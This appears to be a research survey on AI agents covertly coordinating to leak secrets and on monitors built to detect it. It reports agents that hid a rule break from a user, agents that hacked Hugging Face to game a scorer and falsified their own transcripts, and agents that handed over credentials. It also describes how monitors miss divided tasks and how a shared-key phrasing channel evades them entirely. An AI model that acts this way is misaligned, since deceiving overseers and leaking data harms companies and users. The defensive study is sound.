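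Models can also conceal things from users without being under attack. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent from an official tutorial that received an unexpected tool response, broke an explicit rule and hid this from the user. In its reasoning, the agent recognised the rule and discussed the concealment. The behaviour was unprompted, but it occurred in a test, despite the paper's title, and involved only one agent.

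### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case of agents coordinating without permission occurred in July 2026, during an internal OpenAI evaluation of hacking ability. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them communicated on a message board that one agent had set up without authorisation. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the test's automated scorer worked.

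Nobody had told the agents to cooperate. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to cheat. Unlike the agents in Colosseum, these agents acted on their plans. Of the 533 active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90% quickly joined in. They worked for days instead of making one decision, and they had a strong reason to pool their efforts. The gap between planning and acting in Colosseum is therefore weak evidence that capable agents won't carry out plans to collude on long tasks.

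The incident doesn't show how common such behaviour is. The 1,200 agents were at most about 6% of those that OpenAI launched, but many of the others may never have found the board.

The agents hid their coordination mainly through their choice of channel. They discussed their plans in fairly readable messages, and when one of them found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet, it posted them to the board. A monitor that read the board could have recognised much of this without decoding anything. The transcripts were less trustworthy. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified tool calls, all on a small scale. A falsified log also misleads human overseers, although in the cases they saw, the agents wanted to fool only the automated scorer.

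Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days and had access to over a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their account, but they write that nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where noted. The incident is stronger evidence than a laboratory exercise because the agents broke into a real company's systems, but it is not evidence about customers' agents doing ordinary work.

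### What a company finds in ordinary use

The clearest evidence about ordinary work comes from Uber. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detection system that the company has run for over ten months. The system has reached more than 7,200 computers and processes over 10,000 agent sessions a day. A program on each computer collects the records that coding agents keep, including users' prompts, the agents' reasoning and their tool calls. One language model screens every session, and a second investigates the suspicious ones using the tools' source code, descriptions of known attacks and company policies.

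The system found hundreds of credentials, in 26 categories, that had left the company's network by accident. This is passive leakage, much like the over-sharing that AgentLeak measured without an attacker. Uber then added a layer that blocks credentials before they leave. Li and colleagues report a precision of 97.2%, the share of its alarms that were correct. They also write that it detected 206 credentials "across 212 unique credentials", which gives the same percentage. The 212 could be alarms, six of them false, or real credentials, in which case 97.2% is the share of credentials the layer caught rather than its precision. Either way, fairly direct checks seem to work well on credentials in a recognisable form.

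Deliberate attacks were harder to find. Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 42 malicious and 260 harmless tasks from Uber's records. The full system caught 28 of the 42 attacks (67%) and raised no false alarms. The team favoured precision because each alarm triggers an expensive investigation. But with only 260 harmless tasks, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.1%, or around 115 false alarms a day at Uber's volume. If covert coordination is rare, a monitor for it would have the same problem, and most of its alarms would likely be false.

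### What an absence of reports can show

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public report of agents in ordinary commercial use covertly coordinating to pass on a secret. How reassuring this is depends on whether anyone would have noticed. Suppose a fraction p of sessions involves covert coordination, and a detector catches a fraction s of those cases. The chance of finding nothing in n independent sessions is

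(1 − ps)ⁿ,

which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/(ns). A company that finds nothing can therefore rule out rates higher than that with reasonable confidence. For 300,000 sessions, the results are:

| Share of cases that the detector catches | Highest rate that finding nothing leaves plausible |
|---|---|
| 67% | 1 session in 67,000 |
| 1% | 1 session in 1,000 |
| 0% | No limit |

ADR's 67% detection rate applies to the attacks in its benchmark, and nobody has measured its detection rate for covert coordination. That rate is probably high when agents conspire in plain language on a channel the company reads. It is close to zero when the signal is a single choice between two ordinary phrasings, so even millions of sessions without an alert would provide almost no evidence about how often agents signal this way.

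Companies also have little reason to publish embarrassing incidents, and many may not keep the records needed to investigate them. The lack of public reports is still some evidence against frequent, conspicuous coordination on the scale of the Hugging Face incident, because a break-in at another company is hard to keep quiet. It is very weak evidence about whether agents leak information one bit at a time.

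## Can a monitor that reads the whole exchange recognise a divided secret?

A monitor that reads the whole exchange can recognise a divided secret if each piece means something and someone has specified which combination is sensitive. A semantic monitor, unlike PRISM, judges what messages mean and what they achieve together. For example, the hiring freeze, the early audit and the new law firm together point to a sale. To stop the last of these from going out, the monitor needs a record of who has already received the other two, whichever agent sent them. Someone also has to specify that the sale is secret, because a list of suppliers doesn't show that. Lahjouji and Colaco add that accurate data can violate privacy by reaching the wrong recipient or serving the wrong purpose, so the monitor also needs information about who may receive the data and for what purpose.

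Estimating what the recipient already knows is harder. Suppose the contractor puts the chance of a sale at 10%, and each fact is three times as likely if the owners plan to sell as if they don't. If the facts are otherwise unrelated, each one triples the odds, from 1:9 to 1:3, then 1:1, then 3:1, so the contractor's estimate rises from 10% to 25%, then 50%, then 75%. If the agents disclosed only the law firm, the monitor might calculate that the contractor had reached 25%. But a contractor who had already read about the freeze and the audit in a newspaper would be at 75%.

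Agents could try to run this check themselves before they answer. Ogundoyin and Ikram cite a study in which models correctly identified sensitive content 98% of the time but still leaked it in about a third of interactions. That is a good reason to make the check a separate step that can block the answer.

### Asking several agents for one fact

Patil and colleagues tested whether agents can protect a fact that none of them holds alone. They gave each defending agent one table, as in the example of John the customer. Each agent knew what kinds of table the others held, but not what was in them. An attacking agent then questioned them one at a time and tried to infer the sensitive fact. The test had 119 scenarios with both sensitive and harmless inferences. The harmless inferences also required several tables, so a defender couldn't do well by refusing everything.

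Patil and colleagues gave the attacker a correct plan of what to ask and whom, so that bad planning would not make the defences look good. They describe the result as an approximate upper bound on leakage, but it is an upper bound only in the sense that the attacker started with a correct plan. The attacker was always Qwen3-32B, a medium-sized open-weight model, and its plan stayed the same however the defenders reacted.

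The three main defences work as follows:

- With ordinary reasoning, each agent thinks step by step about the question, using only its own table.
- With reasoning about aims, which Patil and colleagues call a theory-of-mind defence, an agent considers the whole series of questions and what the questioner could be trying to learn. It blocks if the questioner seems to be collecting all or most of a known sensitive combination.
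- With shared history and a veto, the agents pool the questions and answers so far, and each votes on whether to answer. One vote to block is enough.

| Defending model | Defence | Sensitive inferences blocked | Legitimate inferences that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Ordinary reasoning | 31.1% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning about aims | 88.8% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | Shared history and veto | 86.5% | 29.8% |
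| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ordinary reasoning | 34.1% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning about aims | 96.6% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Shared history and veto | 89.9% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5 | Ordinary reasoning | 70.5% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5 | Reasoning about aims | 94.2% | 38.4% |
| GPT-5 | Shared history and veto | 88.0% | 33.7% |

Patil and colleagues report that Qwen and Gemini, using ordinary reasoning, blocked 31 to 39% of sensitive inferences. This overstates the models' success, because an inference counts as blocked whenever the attacker fails to reach the answer, for whatever reason. Legitimate inferences failed exactly as often, so there is no sign that these two models recognised which inferences were sensitive. GPT-5 clearly did, since it blocked sensitive inferences about twice as often as legitimate ones failed.

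Reasoning about aims raised the blocking rate to between 89 and 97%, but legitimate inferences also failed more often, by about 12 percentage points on Qwen, 13 on Gemini and only 2 on GPT-5. Shared history with a veto blocked slightly fewer sensitive inferences (86 to 90%), and legitimate inferences failed a little less often than under ordinary reasoning. A stricter measure counts the pairs in which the system both blocked the sensitive inference and allowed the matching legitimate one. Shared history did both in 53 to 62% of pairs, so the agents still got at least one inference wrong in the other 38 to 47%.

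It is less clear that sharing the history caused the improvement. Patil and colleagues also had a single agent vote several times and block if any vote was to block. On Qwen, this blocked 97.1% of sensitive inferences, but 42.6% of legitimate ones failed, and the average score over both was about the same as with shared history. On GPT-5, ordinary reasoning blocked 92.1% of sensitive inferences once the agents also had the sensitive combination and the earlier questions, while 36.0% of legitimate inferences failed. That is about as good as either specialised defence.

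The same additions hardly helped Qwen and Gemini, but the prompt may be partly responsible. As printed, it allows the agent only to answer or to ask another agent. It does not warn about sensitive combinations or include an option to refuse.

The sample is also smaller than it looks. No row of results fits a total of 119 scenarios, and the figures for repeated voting on Qwen fit a total of only 68. Some runs seem to be missing, so differences of a few points between defences mean little.

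### Who flew to Honolulu?

One scenario shows how the defences differ. Alice, the attacker, wants to know which employees took company-funded flights to Honolulu. Her travel notes list employee numbers and flights. Three other agents hold the payment records, the employees' names and departments, and the travel approvals.

Under ordinary reasoning, all three agents answer. Alice learns that Jane Smith from Marketing took flight 702 on a company voucher and that Manager B approved it.

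When the agents reason about Alice's aims, all three refuse her requests, and she has only her own notes. This protects Jane Smith, but it is stricter than the rule the agents were given, which allowed access to part of the combination. Payment methods for a few employees identified by number would have been only part of it. Refusals like this probably explain much of the harm to legitimate requests.

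When the defenders share their history, they release the payment methods and then block the names and the approvals. Alice now knows how each numbered employee paid, but not who they are. (Patil and colleagues describe this as a majority vote, although elsewhere they say that one vote is enough to block.) This is a better compromise, as long as Alice has no staff directory. If she has one, she can work out from the payment records that Jane Smith flew on a voucher. The defenders can't tell whether she has one, because they only have a record of what she asked.

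The defenders also had considerable help, because the prompt for both specialised defences states which combination is dangerous. The software company may not have thought to write down that a freeze, an audit and a law firm together point to a sale. If a company lets its agents release 100 facts, there are 161,700 possible sets of three, and an agent would have to pick out the few dangerous ones.

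### Harmful tasks in harmless-looking parts

Safety researchers have studied a related problem, in which a user splits a harmful task into parts and gives them to an agent one at a time. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces DecompBench, a set of 253 such tasks, including data theft, invoice fraud and tampering with audit records, with an average of six parts each. Six of the seven agents tested refused 88 to 96% of the tasks when given them whole, but only 6 to 17% when given them in parts. Those six completed at most 3% of the whole tasks and 43 to 68% of the divided ones. The seventh, Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused only 24% of the tasks even when given them whole.

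Three guard models (classifiers trained to flag harmful text) labelled about 97% of the parts harmless. If each part's label were independent of the others, a guard model would flag at least one part of a six-part task only 17% of the time (1 − 0.97⁶). Kothamasu and colleagues cleared the agent's history between parts to imitate an attacker who uses a new account for each. Their results therefore show how poorly the guard models work when they judge each part alone, but not how much seeing the history would help.

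*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026) makes that comparison. The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work. Some contain divided tasks, some contain malicious instructions planted in a tool's output, and others are harmless controls.

A monitor gets credit only if its first alarm falls inside the harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In one 72-message transcript about stolen passwords, the window runs from message 25 to message 68. An alarm at message 1 would interrupt an agent that had done nothing wrong, and an alarm at message 71 would come after the theft.

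The table gives results on divided tasks for monitors built on Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small open-weight model. AUROC is the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful transcript above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The other columns give results when false alarms are limited to at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

| What the monitor reads and judges | AUROC | Harmful transcripts caught | First alarm inside the window |
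|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message only | 0.904 | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation, judging the intent behind it | 0.960 | 96% | 17% |
| The whole conversation, judging the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94% | 43% |
| Quotes that another model call picked from the conversation | 0.953 | 93% | 50% |

History improved detection on all nine models in the comparison, by 0.03 to 0.09 in AUROC. The benefit for timing is less certain. Pramod and colleagues picked the threshold that gave each monitor its best timing score on the test data. When they instead fixed the thresholds in advance on separate harmless transcripts, the monitor that judged the latest action in context was on time in 21% of cases, compared with 33% for the monitor without history.

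Most badly timed alarms came too early, which may not be a serious fault. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of these early alarms and found that 18 flagged preparation for the harmful act, such as drafting a forged document. Two flagged steps that were already harmful, and one was a plain mistake.

A monitor's accuracy can depend more on what it judges than on how much it reads. On the transcripts with planted instructions, the monitor scored 0.52, close to guessing, when it judged the intent of the whole conversation. The harmless transcripts also contained planted instructions, but the agent had ignored them. When the monitor instead judged the agent's latest action in the same conversation, it scored 0.985. A monitor for secrets should likewise judge what an agent discloses and to whom, because alarming text does not reliably show how the agent acted on it.

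### From divided tasks to divided secrets

Tracking history also works well for secrets made of meaningful facts, because a monitor that follows what each recipient has received can catch a combination that no single message reveals. The alarm must also be timely, which here means that if any three pieces reveal the secret, the monitor has to act before the third is sent, because information can't be recalled. An alarm after the first piece is early, but it may be the only one that leaves time for a human to review the exchange.

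The encouraging scores do not carry over easily to divided secrets. The monitor that read only the latest message already scored 0.904, so the parts of these tasks were often visibly harmful on their own. With perfect secret shares, which reveal nothing individually, the equivalent monitor would score 0.5.

A harmful task also tends to become visible in the end, when the agent sends the email or changes the database, whereas a secret may be pieced together only on the contractor's computer or in the contractor's head. Half a fraud usually achieves nothing, but two of the three facts about the sale already bring the contractor from 10% to 50%. The monitor's designers therefore have to decide how much partial knowledge to tolerate.

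The agents in these tests weren't hiding anything either. The user had split up the task, and the agent did its part openly, usually writing down what it was about to do. In strategic leakage, the agent itself divides the secret and has a reason to make its notes look innocent. Pramod and colleagues accept that good results on their benchmark are not evidence of how a monitor would perform against a deliberate adversary. They cite one study closer to that case, in which an agent spread a covert side task over several changes to a program. Simply giving monitors more history didn't help, but a monitor that kept a running record of suspicious signs caught the side task.

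### Does more history always help?

Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, compared monitors on 26 attacks spread over many separate sessions. One monitor judged each session alone, another read the full log, and a third read only the 50 messages that a ranking program had picked as most suspicious. Azarafrooz then had another model reword the sessions so that fewer looked harmful alone, and ran the monitors again.

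| Monitor | Attacks caught, original wording | Attacks caught after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 |
| Full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 |
| 50 selected messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 |

After the rewording, the monitor that judged each session separately missed 12 attacks, and the monitor that read the full log caught five of them. But the full-log monitor also missed six attacks that were visible in a single session. Even the longest log filled only 15% of the model's context window, and Azarafrooz concludes that the large amount of ordinary work in the log diluted the signs of an attack. Azarafrooz says these numbers show a direction at best, because they come from 26 attacks and one family of models.

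A monitor that reads only selected messages must select the right ones, but a harmless fact may not look important until the other facts arrive. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) therefore keeps a checklist for each user. After every session, a model marks which components of known harmful projects the session produced, and the marks are permanent. The monitor raises an alarm when a user has collected enough components of any one project. In 336 scenarios, this caught 75.0% of attacks, compared with 44.6% for a monitor that judged sessions separately and 72.0% for one that read the 20 most suspicious messages.

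A checklist would suit divided facts quite well. The software company could record which of the three facts about the sale each outsider has received, and repeated or irrelevant messages would not remove anything from the list. But the checklist would share the method's main weakness, which is that experts have to list the components in advance. It also fails if the contractor uses another name to ask for one of the facts, or gets it from a colleague. Isak and Dressman tested only attackers who stayed with one account.

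### False alarms and the cost of reading

A 10% false alarm rate is useful for comparing monitors, but far too high for most companies. At Uber's 10,000 agent sessions a day, it would mean about 1,000 false alarms. But when Pramod and colleagues lowered the allowed rate to 2%, five of six main results for Gemma had no usable threshold, because the monitor gave too many harmless transcripts the highest possible score.

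Monitors also flagged agents that behaved well. Pramod and colleagues copied the harmful transcripts and changed them so that the agent refuses at the first harmful step. Monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28 to 48% of these copies on most models, because of what came before the refusal. The monitor that judged the intent of the whole conversation flagged at least 82% on nearly every model, and it usually scored the refusal itself as highly suspicious. An agent that declines to reveal the sale and explains why could be flagged too.

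Much lower rates are possible for a narrow subject. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's filters against requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. These filters read each answer together with the conversation that led to it, and they flagged 0.05% of real traffic, which would be five sessions a day at Uber's volume. False alarms are more common on questions close to the guarded subject. When *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested the previous version on questions related to chemistry, it blocked a further 3.4% that the model itself would have answered. A monitor that guards the sale would similarly flag finance staff by mistake most often, because they have good reasons to discuss audits and lawyers.

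Reading everything is also slow and expensive. A monitor that rereads the whole history after each of n messages has to read

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

messages in total. For 100 messages, that is 5,050 instead of 100. Cunningham and colleagues reduced their computing costs by having a small classifier screen all traffic and pass only about 10% to a larger one. Together with other improvements, this made the system 5.4 times cheaper. The screening works because a request for weapons help tends to look at least slightly suspicious. If every piece of a divided secret looks innocent, a cheap first check may discard exactly the messages that the second one needs to compare.

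### Who watches the pooled history?

A monitor that can recognise a combination has to bring the pieces together, so it creates the collection the company wanted to avoid. In the shared-history defence, the agents pass each other their answers as well as the questions. An agent that holds only payment records may then receive names another agent has released. This could count as a leak by AgentLeak's standard. An intruder who broke into the monitor would get the combined record without questioning the agents.

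A checklist exposes less because it can record that a recipient knows about the audit without storing the conversation. But the list of dangerous combinations is sensitive too, since anyone who reads it learns that the freeze, the audit and the law firm are connected, and can probably guess why.

Stopping people from spreading questions over several accounts requires still more data. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts through payment details, devices or internet addresses. Pramod and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor is a form of surveillance, and that false alarms expose innocent users to interruptions and human review. A company can limit the intrusion by pooling only the exchanges that concern a few named secrets, but then it must know in advance which secrets someone might try to divide.

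A monitor can pool only the messages it has access to. Pramod and colleagues point out that if a company controls all the agents, it can merge their transcripts and treat them as one. If one of the agents belongs to a contractor, the company gets only its own side of the conversation.

### When the messages carry no recognisable meaning

Everything so far has relied on pieces that mean something to a reader who knows the secret. That isn't always so. Suppose the coder and the contractor share a random bit K that nobody else knows. The coder's choice between two ordinary phrasings depends on both K and the board's decision, in such a way that each phrasing is equally likely whatever the board decided. If S is the decision and M the phrasing, and a sale is as likely as not, then

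I(S; M) = 0, but I(S; M | K) = 1 bit.

The contractor, who has K, learns the decision. For anyone without K, the phrasing and the decision are unrelated, even for a monitor that has the board memo, understands the report perfectly and has a complete record of every message. Knowing which two phrasings to look for wouldn't help, because the coder uses each of them half the time whatever the decision is. Collecting more reports wouldn't help either if the pair use a fresh random bit for every decision.

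This is the two-share scheme again, except that one share never passes through the monitored channel. A monitor that reads the whole exchange therefore sees only one of the two shares needed to recover the secret.

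## Can the use or release of a secret be measured as it happens?

The contractor needs both the coder's phrasing and the random bit that the two share, so no one can learn about the sale from the messages alone. But the coder has to combine that bit with the board memo to choose a phrasing, and this may leave traces in the model's internal state. A defender can look for these traces, or keep a running total of how much each agent could have leaked and stop the agent when the total reaches a limit. Researchers have built prototypes of both methods that work fairly well for passwords and keys, but a secret as small as the board's decision is much harder to protect.

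### Signs inside the model

Each layer of a language model represents every token it processes as a list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from these numbers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) explains that probes began as a way to find out what information a model holds and where, and that researchers now also use them as safety monitors. Using a probe requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for many commercial models.

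Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, built a probe to detect that an agent is about to give away a credential, before it has written anything. The probe uses the activations at the end of the prompt, where the model has processed both the credential and the request and is about to write its first word. Activations at the credential itself would not reveal a malicious request that comes later in the context, because in these models a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it.

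The probe measures how far the activations there are from their usual values. Chauhan and Revankar ran 500 harmless prompts and recorded the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each activation. For a new prompt with activations z, the distance in one layer is

d = √( Σ (zᵢ − μᵢ)² / (σᵢ² + 0.001) ),

so an activation that normally varies a lot has to move further to count. A small neural network turns the distances from the last quarter or so of the layers into a single score. It receives only one number per layer, so it can detect that the model's state is unusual, but not what is unusual about it.

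On Qwen-7B, this probe had an AUROC of 0.998 and a false positive rate of 1.5%. The best detector based on the finished output had an AUROC of 0.90. Chauhan and Revankar warn that these are laboratory results, obtained with credentials in known positions. The comparison also favours the probe, because the positive cases were attack prompts and the probe's input reflects the whole prompt. The probe may have detected the attacker's request rather than the model's use of the key.

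Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, makes a fairer comparison. One agent held a secret, such as an access token, that its operator had told it never to share, and a second agent kept asking for it for up to 20 rounds. The first agent often refused several times and then gave in. On Qwen3-32B, a probe at the end of the prompt scored 0.98 at identifying the model call that would leak the secret. A simple classifier trained on the same labelled calls, but using only the words of the latest message, scored 0.96. The difference is within the noise, so most of what the probe detected was available in the text. The warning also comes late. In development runs, the probe scored only 0.75 one call before the leak, and 0.53 at predicting whether the agent would ever leak.

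### Detecting the work of disguise

A probe can also look for signs that the model is encoding something. Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, had models disguise data in nine ways, trained a probe on eight of them and tested it on the ninth. The average AUROC was between 0.975 and 1.000, depending on the model, so the models seem to do something similar internally whatever the disguise.

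They then tested a monitor on an agent built on Qwen-7B in 126 scenarios, 81 of which were attacks. The monitor takes one reading while the agent writes. It takes another just before the agent starts, because an agent may use a tool to do the encoding instead of doing it itself. Together, the two readings scored 0.918. The agent refused 27 of the attacks, and the monitor caught 50 of the other 54.

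Revankar and colleagues compare the 0.918 with 0.518 for detection from the output alone, which is close to guessing. This comparison overstates the benefit of looking inside the model, because the 0.518 comes from a single weak detector that measures how surprising the text is. That figure also comes from a different set of responses, on which the share of digits in the text scored 0.874 and the probe scored 0.969.

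The rate of false alarms varied widely between models. On 46 harmless tasks that involved encoding, such as explaining how a standard format works, the monitor flagged none with Qwen-7B, 18.8% with Mistral-7B and all of them with Phi-3.5, so a company that runs Phi-3.5 could not use it. The probe had nevertheless scored a perfect 1.000 on Phi-3.5 in the test with nine disguises. Revankar and colleagues attribute the false alarms to Phi-3.5 rather than to a failure of the probe, because the model's activations do not separate explaining an encoding from using one.

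None of these tests covers encoding a secret by choosing between two ordinary phrasings, which takes very little encoding work. The closest case is hiding data in the paraphrase of a story, which was the hardest disguise to detect on Mistral-7B, with an AUROC of 0.762.

*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure the influence of an input directly, in bits. The method slightly alters the model's internal representation of a passage and calculates how much the probabilities of the next token shift. In the paper's example, an applicant has hidden an instruction in a CV, and that instruction scores 82 bits of influence on the agent's recommendation, compared with 27 for the company's own hiring criteria. A computer-checked proof establishes that the score is an upper bound on the information that flows, but only in the limit of very small alterations. Changing a memo from "approved"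 to "rejected" is too large an alteration for the proof to apply, so it gives no bound on how much the coder's report reveals about the sale.

### From a good score to a usable alarm

A high AUROC does not guarantee a useful alarm, because it averages over every possible threshold, including those that would flag half of all harmless traffic. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) measured how many cases monitors catch when the threshold is set for 5% false alarms. The first three rows below are Gao's results, and the last is Raghav's.

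| What the monitor had to detect | AUROC | Caught at a threshold set for 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 0.957 | 64% |
| Coming refusals | 0.935 | 72% |
| Harmful acts after a planted instruction | 0.922 | 0 of 38 |
| Calls that leak a secret | 0.98 | 82% |

A few harmless cases with very high scores can cause a result like the one in the third row, because they push the threshold above the score of every harmful case.

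Checking an agent repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. If each check has a 5% false alarm rate and the checks are independent, a harmless task with 20 checks has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of setting off at least one alarm. Raghav found at least one flag in 59% of the episodes in which the agent never gave in. With a threshold strict enough to flag only about one in twenty of those episodes, the probe caught 10 of 38 leaks.

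Proving that a threshold is strict enough also takes data. To be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is at most 5%, a company needs at least 59 independent harmless tasks, because 59 is the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ is below 0.05. For a rate of 0.1%, which would still mean ten false alarms a day at Uber's volume, it needs 2,995 tasks.

Raghav's probe also flagged disclosures that the rules allowed. When Raghav replayed leaking calls with a rule that permitted sharing, the median change in the probe's score was zero. In the software pipeline, a similar probe might flag the coder each time it logs in to the database. A probe is therefore better used to trigger a check on the recipient than to stop the agent by itself.

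### Planting fake secrets

Chauhan and Revankar also plant honeytokens, which are fake credentials that no honest task needs. If one turns up in an agent's output, something has gone wrong, whatever the agent's reasons. Suppose there are m real credentials and k fake ones in the agent's context, and an attacker picks one at random. If the detector misses a leaked honeytoken with probability β, the chance of catching the attacker is

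P = k / (m + k) × (1 − β).

With one real key, nine fakes and a miss rate of 1%, the chance of catching the attacker is 89%. This assumes that the attacker can't tell the fakes from the real key. Chauhan and Revankar generate fakes that resemble real credentials of the same format, and leave the tool software to match each credential to its service. If the attacker can tell which string opens the database, it can avoid the fakes, and the chance of catching it falls to zero.

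The method doesn't suit the board memo. The company could plant false memos about a sale, but honest agents might act on them, and a signal in the coder's phrasing would not contain any planted text.

### Adding up small leaks

An agent can also give away a key one character at a time, so that no single answer looks dangerous. NIMBUS, another part of Chauhan and Revankar's system, estimates how many bits each answer reveals and keeps a running total for the conversation.

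The estimate comes from a guessing game. A neural network receives the answer, the conversation so far and 17 candidate sets of secrets, one real and 16 decoys. It divides its confidence among them. If the real set gets a share p, the estimated leakage is

Î = log₂(17p).

If an answer contains no clues, p is 1/17 and the estimate is zero. If the network gives the real set a probability of 1/2, the estimate is 3.09 bits. At a probability of 1, the estimate is log₂ 17, or about 4.09 bits, the maximum for a single answer. Researchers call such an estimator contrastive because it learns by comparing the true case with false ones.

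The test used 50 synthetic conversations of 20 turns, each with four to eight small leaks. With a limit of 10 bits, NIMBUS detected 90% of the conversations, at turn 9 on average. Detectors that judged each answer alone caught far fewer. A search for the literal secret caught none, a honeytoken detector 6% and a guard model 12%. Chauhan and Revankar call this result preliminary because they wrote the conversations themselves. Every conversation contained an attack, so the reported absence of false blocks is weak evidence that NIMBUS wouldn't block long, innocent ones. If NIMBUS overestimated leakage by 0.1 bits per answer, an honest agent would reach the 10-bit limit after 100 answers.

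NIMBUS missed conversations in which the leaks came early and the exchange ended before the total reached the limit. The ceiling makes this weakness worse because two answers can add at most 8.17 bits, so the total can't reach a 10-bit limit before the third answer, even if the agent prints the whole 128-bit key in the first. Chauhan and Revankar leave such large leaks to the probe and the text filters. More decoys would raise the ceiling, but each extra bit requires twice as many candidates, and measuring all 128 bits would take 2¹²⁸ candidates.

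NIMBUS also can't certify that a leak stayed below a limit. A contrastive estimate is, on average, no higher than the true mutual information. A total of 3 bits is therefore evidence that at least about 3 bits leaked, but the true figure could be 100. To enforce a limit, a company needs a number guaranteed to be at least as large as the leak. Chauhan and Revankar acknowledge this limitation and describe their total as a warning signal. When the coder and the contractor share a random bit, even a perfect estimate of the leak from the messages alone would be zero.

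### What a 10-bit budget protects

Even a perfect meter would not solve strategic confinement. A guaranteed limit of 10 bits would leave 2¹¹⁸ candidates for the database key, and trying them all at a trillion guesses a second would take about ten quadrillion years.

But the coder could fully disclose the sale and still be nine bits under the limit, so the company would need a separate, much lower limit for information about the sale.

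### Guaranteeing a limit

Yuan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Only Disclosure*, show that a system can guarantee a limit if it controls how the model picks its words. In their system, ADLER, a small model on the user's device reads a private document, while a powerful cloud model sees only what the user has approved, such as the question. For each token, the cloud model supplies a set of probabilities p, which can't depend on anything private beyond the answer so far. The device shifts them towards what the document supports, giving new probabilities μ, and picks the token from those. A ledger charges for the shift:

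charge = Σ μ(x) log₂ [μ(x) / p(x)].

Once the budget runs out, the device uses the cloud's probabilities unchanged. The document can affect the answer only through these shifts, and the cloud receives only pieces of the answer. The total charge therefore limits the mutual information between the document and everything the cloud receives.

If the public probabilities are split evenly between two phrasings and the memo determines which one is used, the ledger records 1 bit, whether or not the reader shares a code with the writer. A ledger of this kind would therefore also cover the coder's shared random bit, if that bit counts as part of the private material.

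Yuan and colleagues also give a rule for choosing the budget. If a secret has m equally likely values and the company accepts a probability r that someone guesses it, the budget must be at most

r log₂(rm) + (1 − r) log₂[(1 − r) / (1 − 1/m)].

To keep the chance of guessing the sale correctly at 60% or below, total leakage must not exceed 0.029 bits. By the same formula, a limit of 10 bits on average still allows a thief about an 8% chance of guessing all 128 bits of the key. For example, an agent that printed the whole key in one session out of 13 and revealed nothing in the others would leak only 9.8 bits on average. The figure of 2¹¹⁸ candidates therefore holds only if the limit applies to every session, not just to the average.

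The guarantee can make the system much less useful. With an unlimited budget and a half-billion-parameter model on the device, ADLER solved 77% of arithmetic problems whose numbers were hidden from the cloud, using an average of 104 bits per answer. With a budget of 23 bits, it solved 1%, the same as the cloud model alone. Questions about documents needed fewer bits, and on one test a 23-bit budget kept nearly all of the improvement. A 23-bit budget might be acceptable for a long key, but it is about 800 times the budget for the sale.

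### A ledger for each destination

Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, proposes a separate account for each destination. The monitor estimates the most that a message could be hiding and charges that amount to the account, which refills at a fixed rate. When the account is empty, it delays or cancels further suspicious messages. With a maximum balance of C bits and a refill of r bits a day, the charges over t days can't exceed

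C + rt.

With a balance of 10 bits and a refill of 1 bit a day, the whole database key would take at least 118 days to leak. If the company changes the key every 30 days, at most 40 bits of any one key can leak, which leaves 2⁸⁸ possible keys. These limits don't prevent news of the sale from leaking on the first day.

Metere deliberately overestimates what a message could hide, which is safer than underestimating it but lets innocent attachments use up the balance. The estimate is an upper limit only for the hiding places that the monitor can measure, so a choice between two ordinary phrasings might not reduce the balance. Metere accepts that an agent can always convey one bit by sending or withholding a message, and one bit is enough for the sale. Metere works at a company, Enclawed, and designed both the monitor and the attacks that tested it, so the paper's strong results need independent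 confirmation.

### What the total has to include

A ledger counts only the leakage in the channels it monitors. Chauhan and Revankar call tool arguments a severe blind spot of their prototype, because agents often use credentials in tool calls rather than in ordinary text. They suggest applying the same checks to each call before the system sends it. But a legitimate login transmits the whole password, which would use up a 10-bit budget at once. The ledger therefore needs a record of which recipients may receive which secrets, and must count only the disclosures that this record doesn't permit.

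Discarded text can leak secrets too. Yuan and colleagues tested a common way of speeding up models, in which a small model drafts the next few words and a large one in the cloud accepts or rejects them. They hid a six-digit code in private documents and asked for it 48 times. The code never appeared in an answer, but in five sessions the cloud received the whole code in drafts that it then rejected. Some teams of agents exchange hidden states instead of text, and those hidden states need their own monitors.

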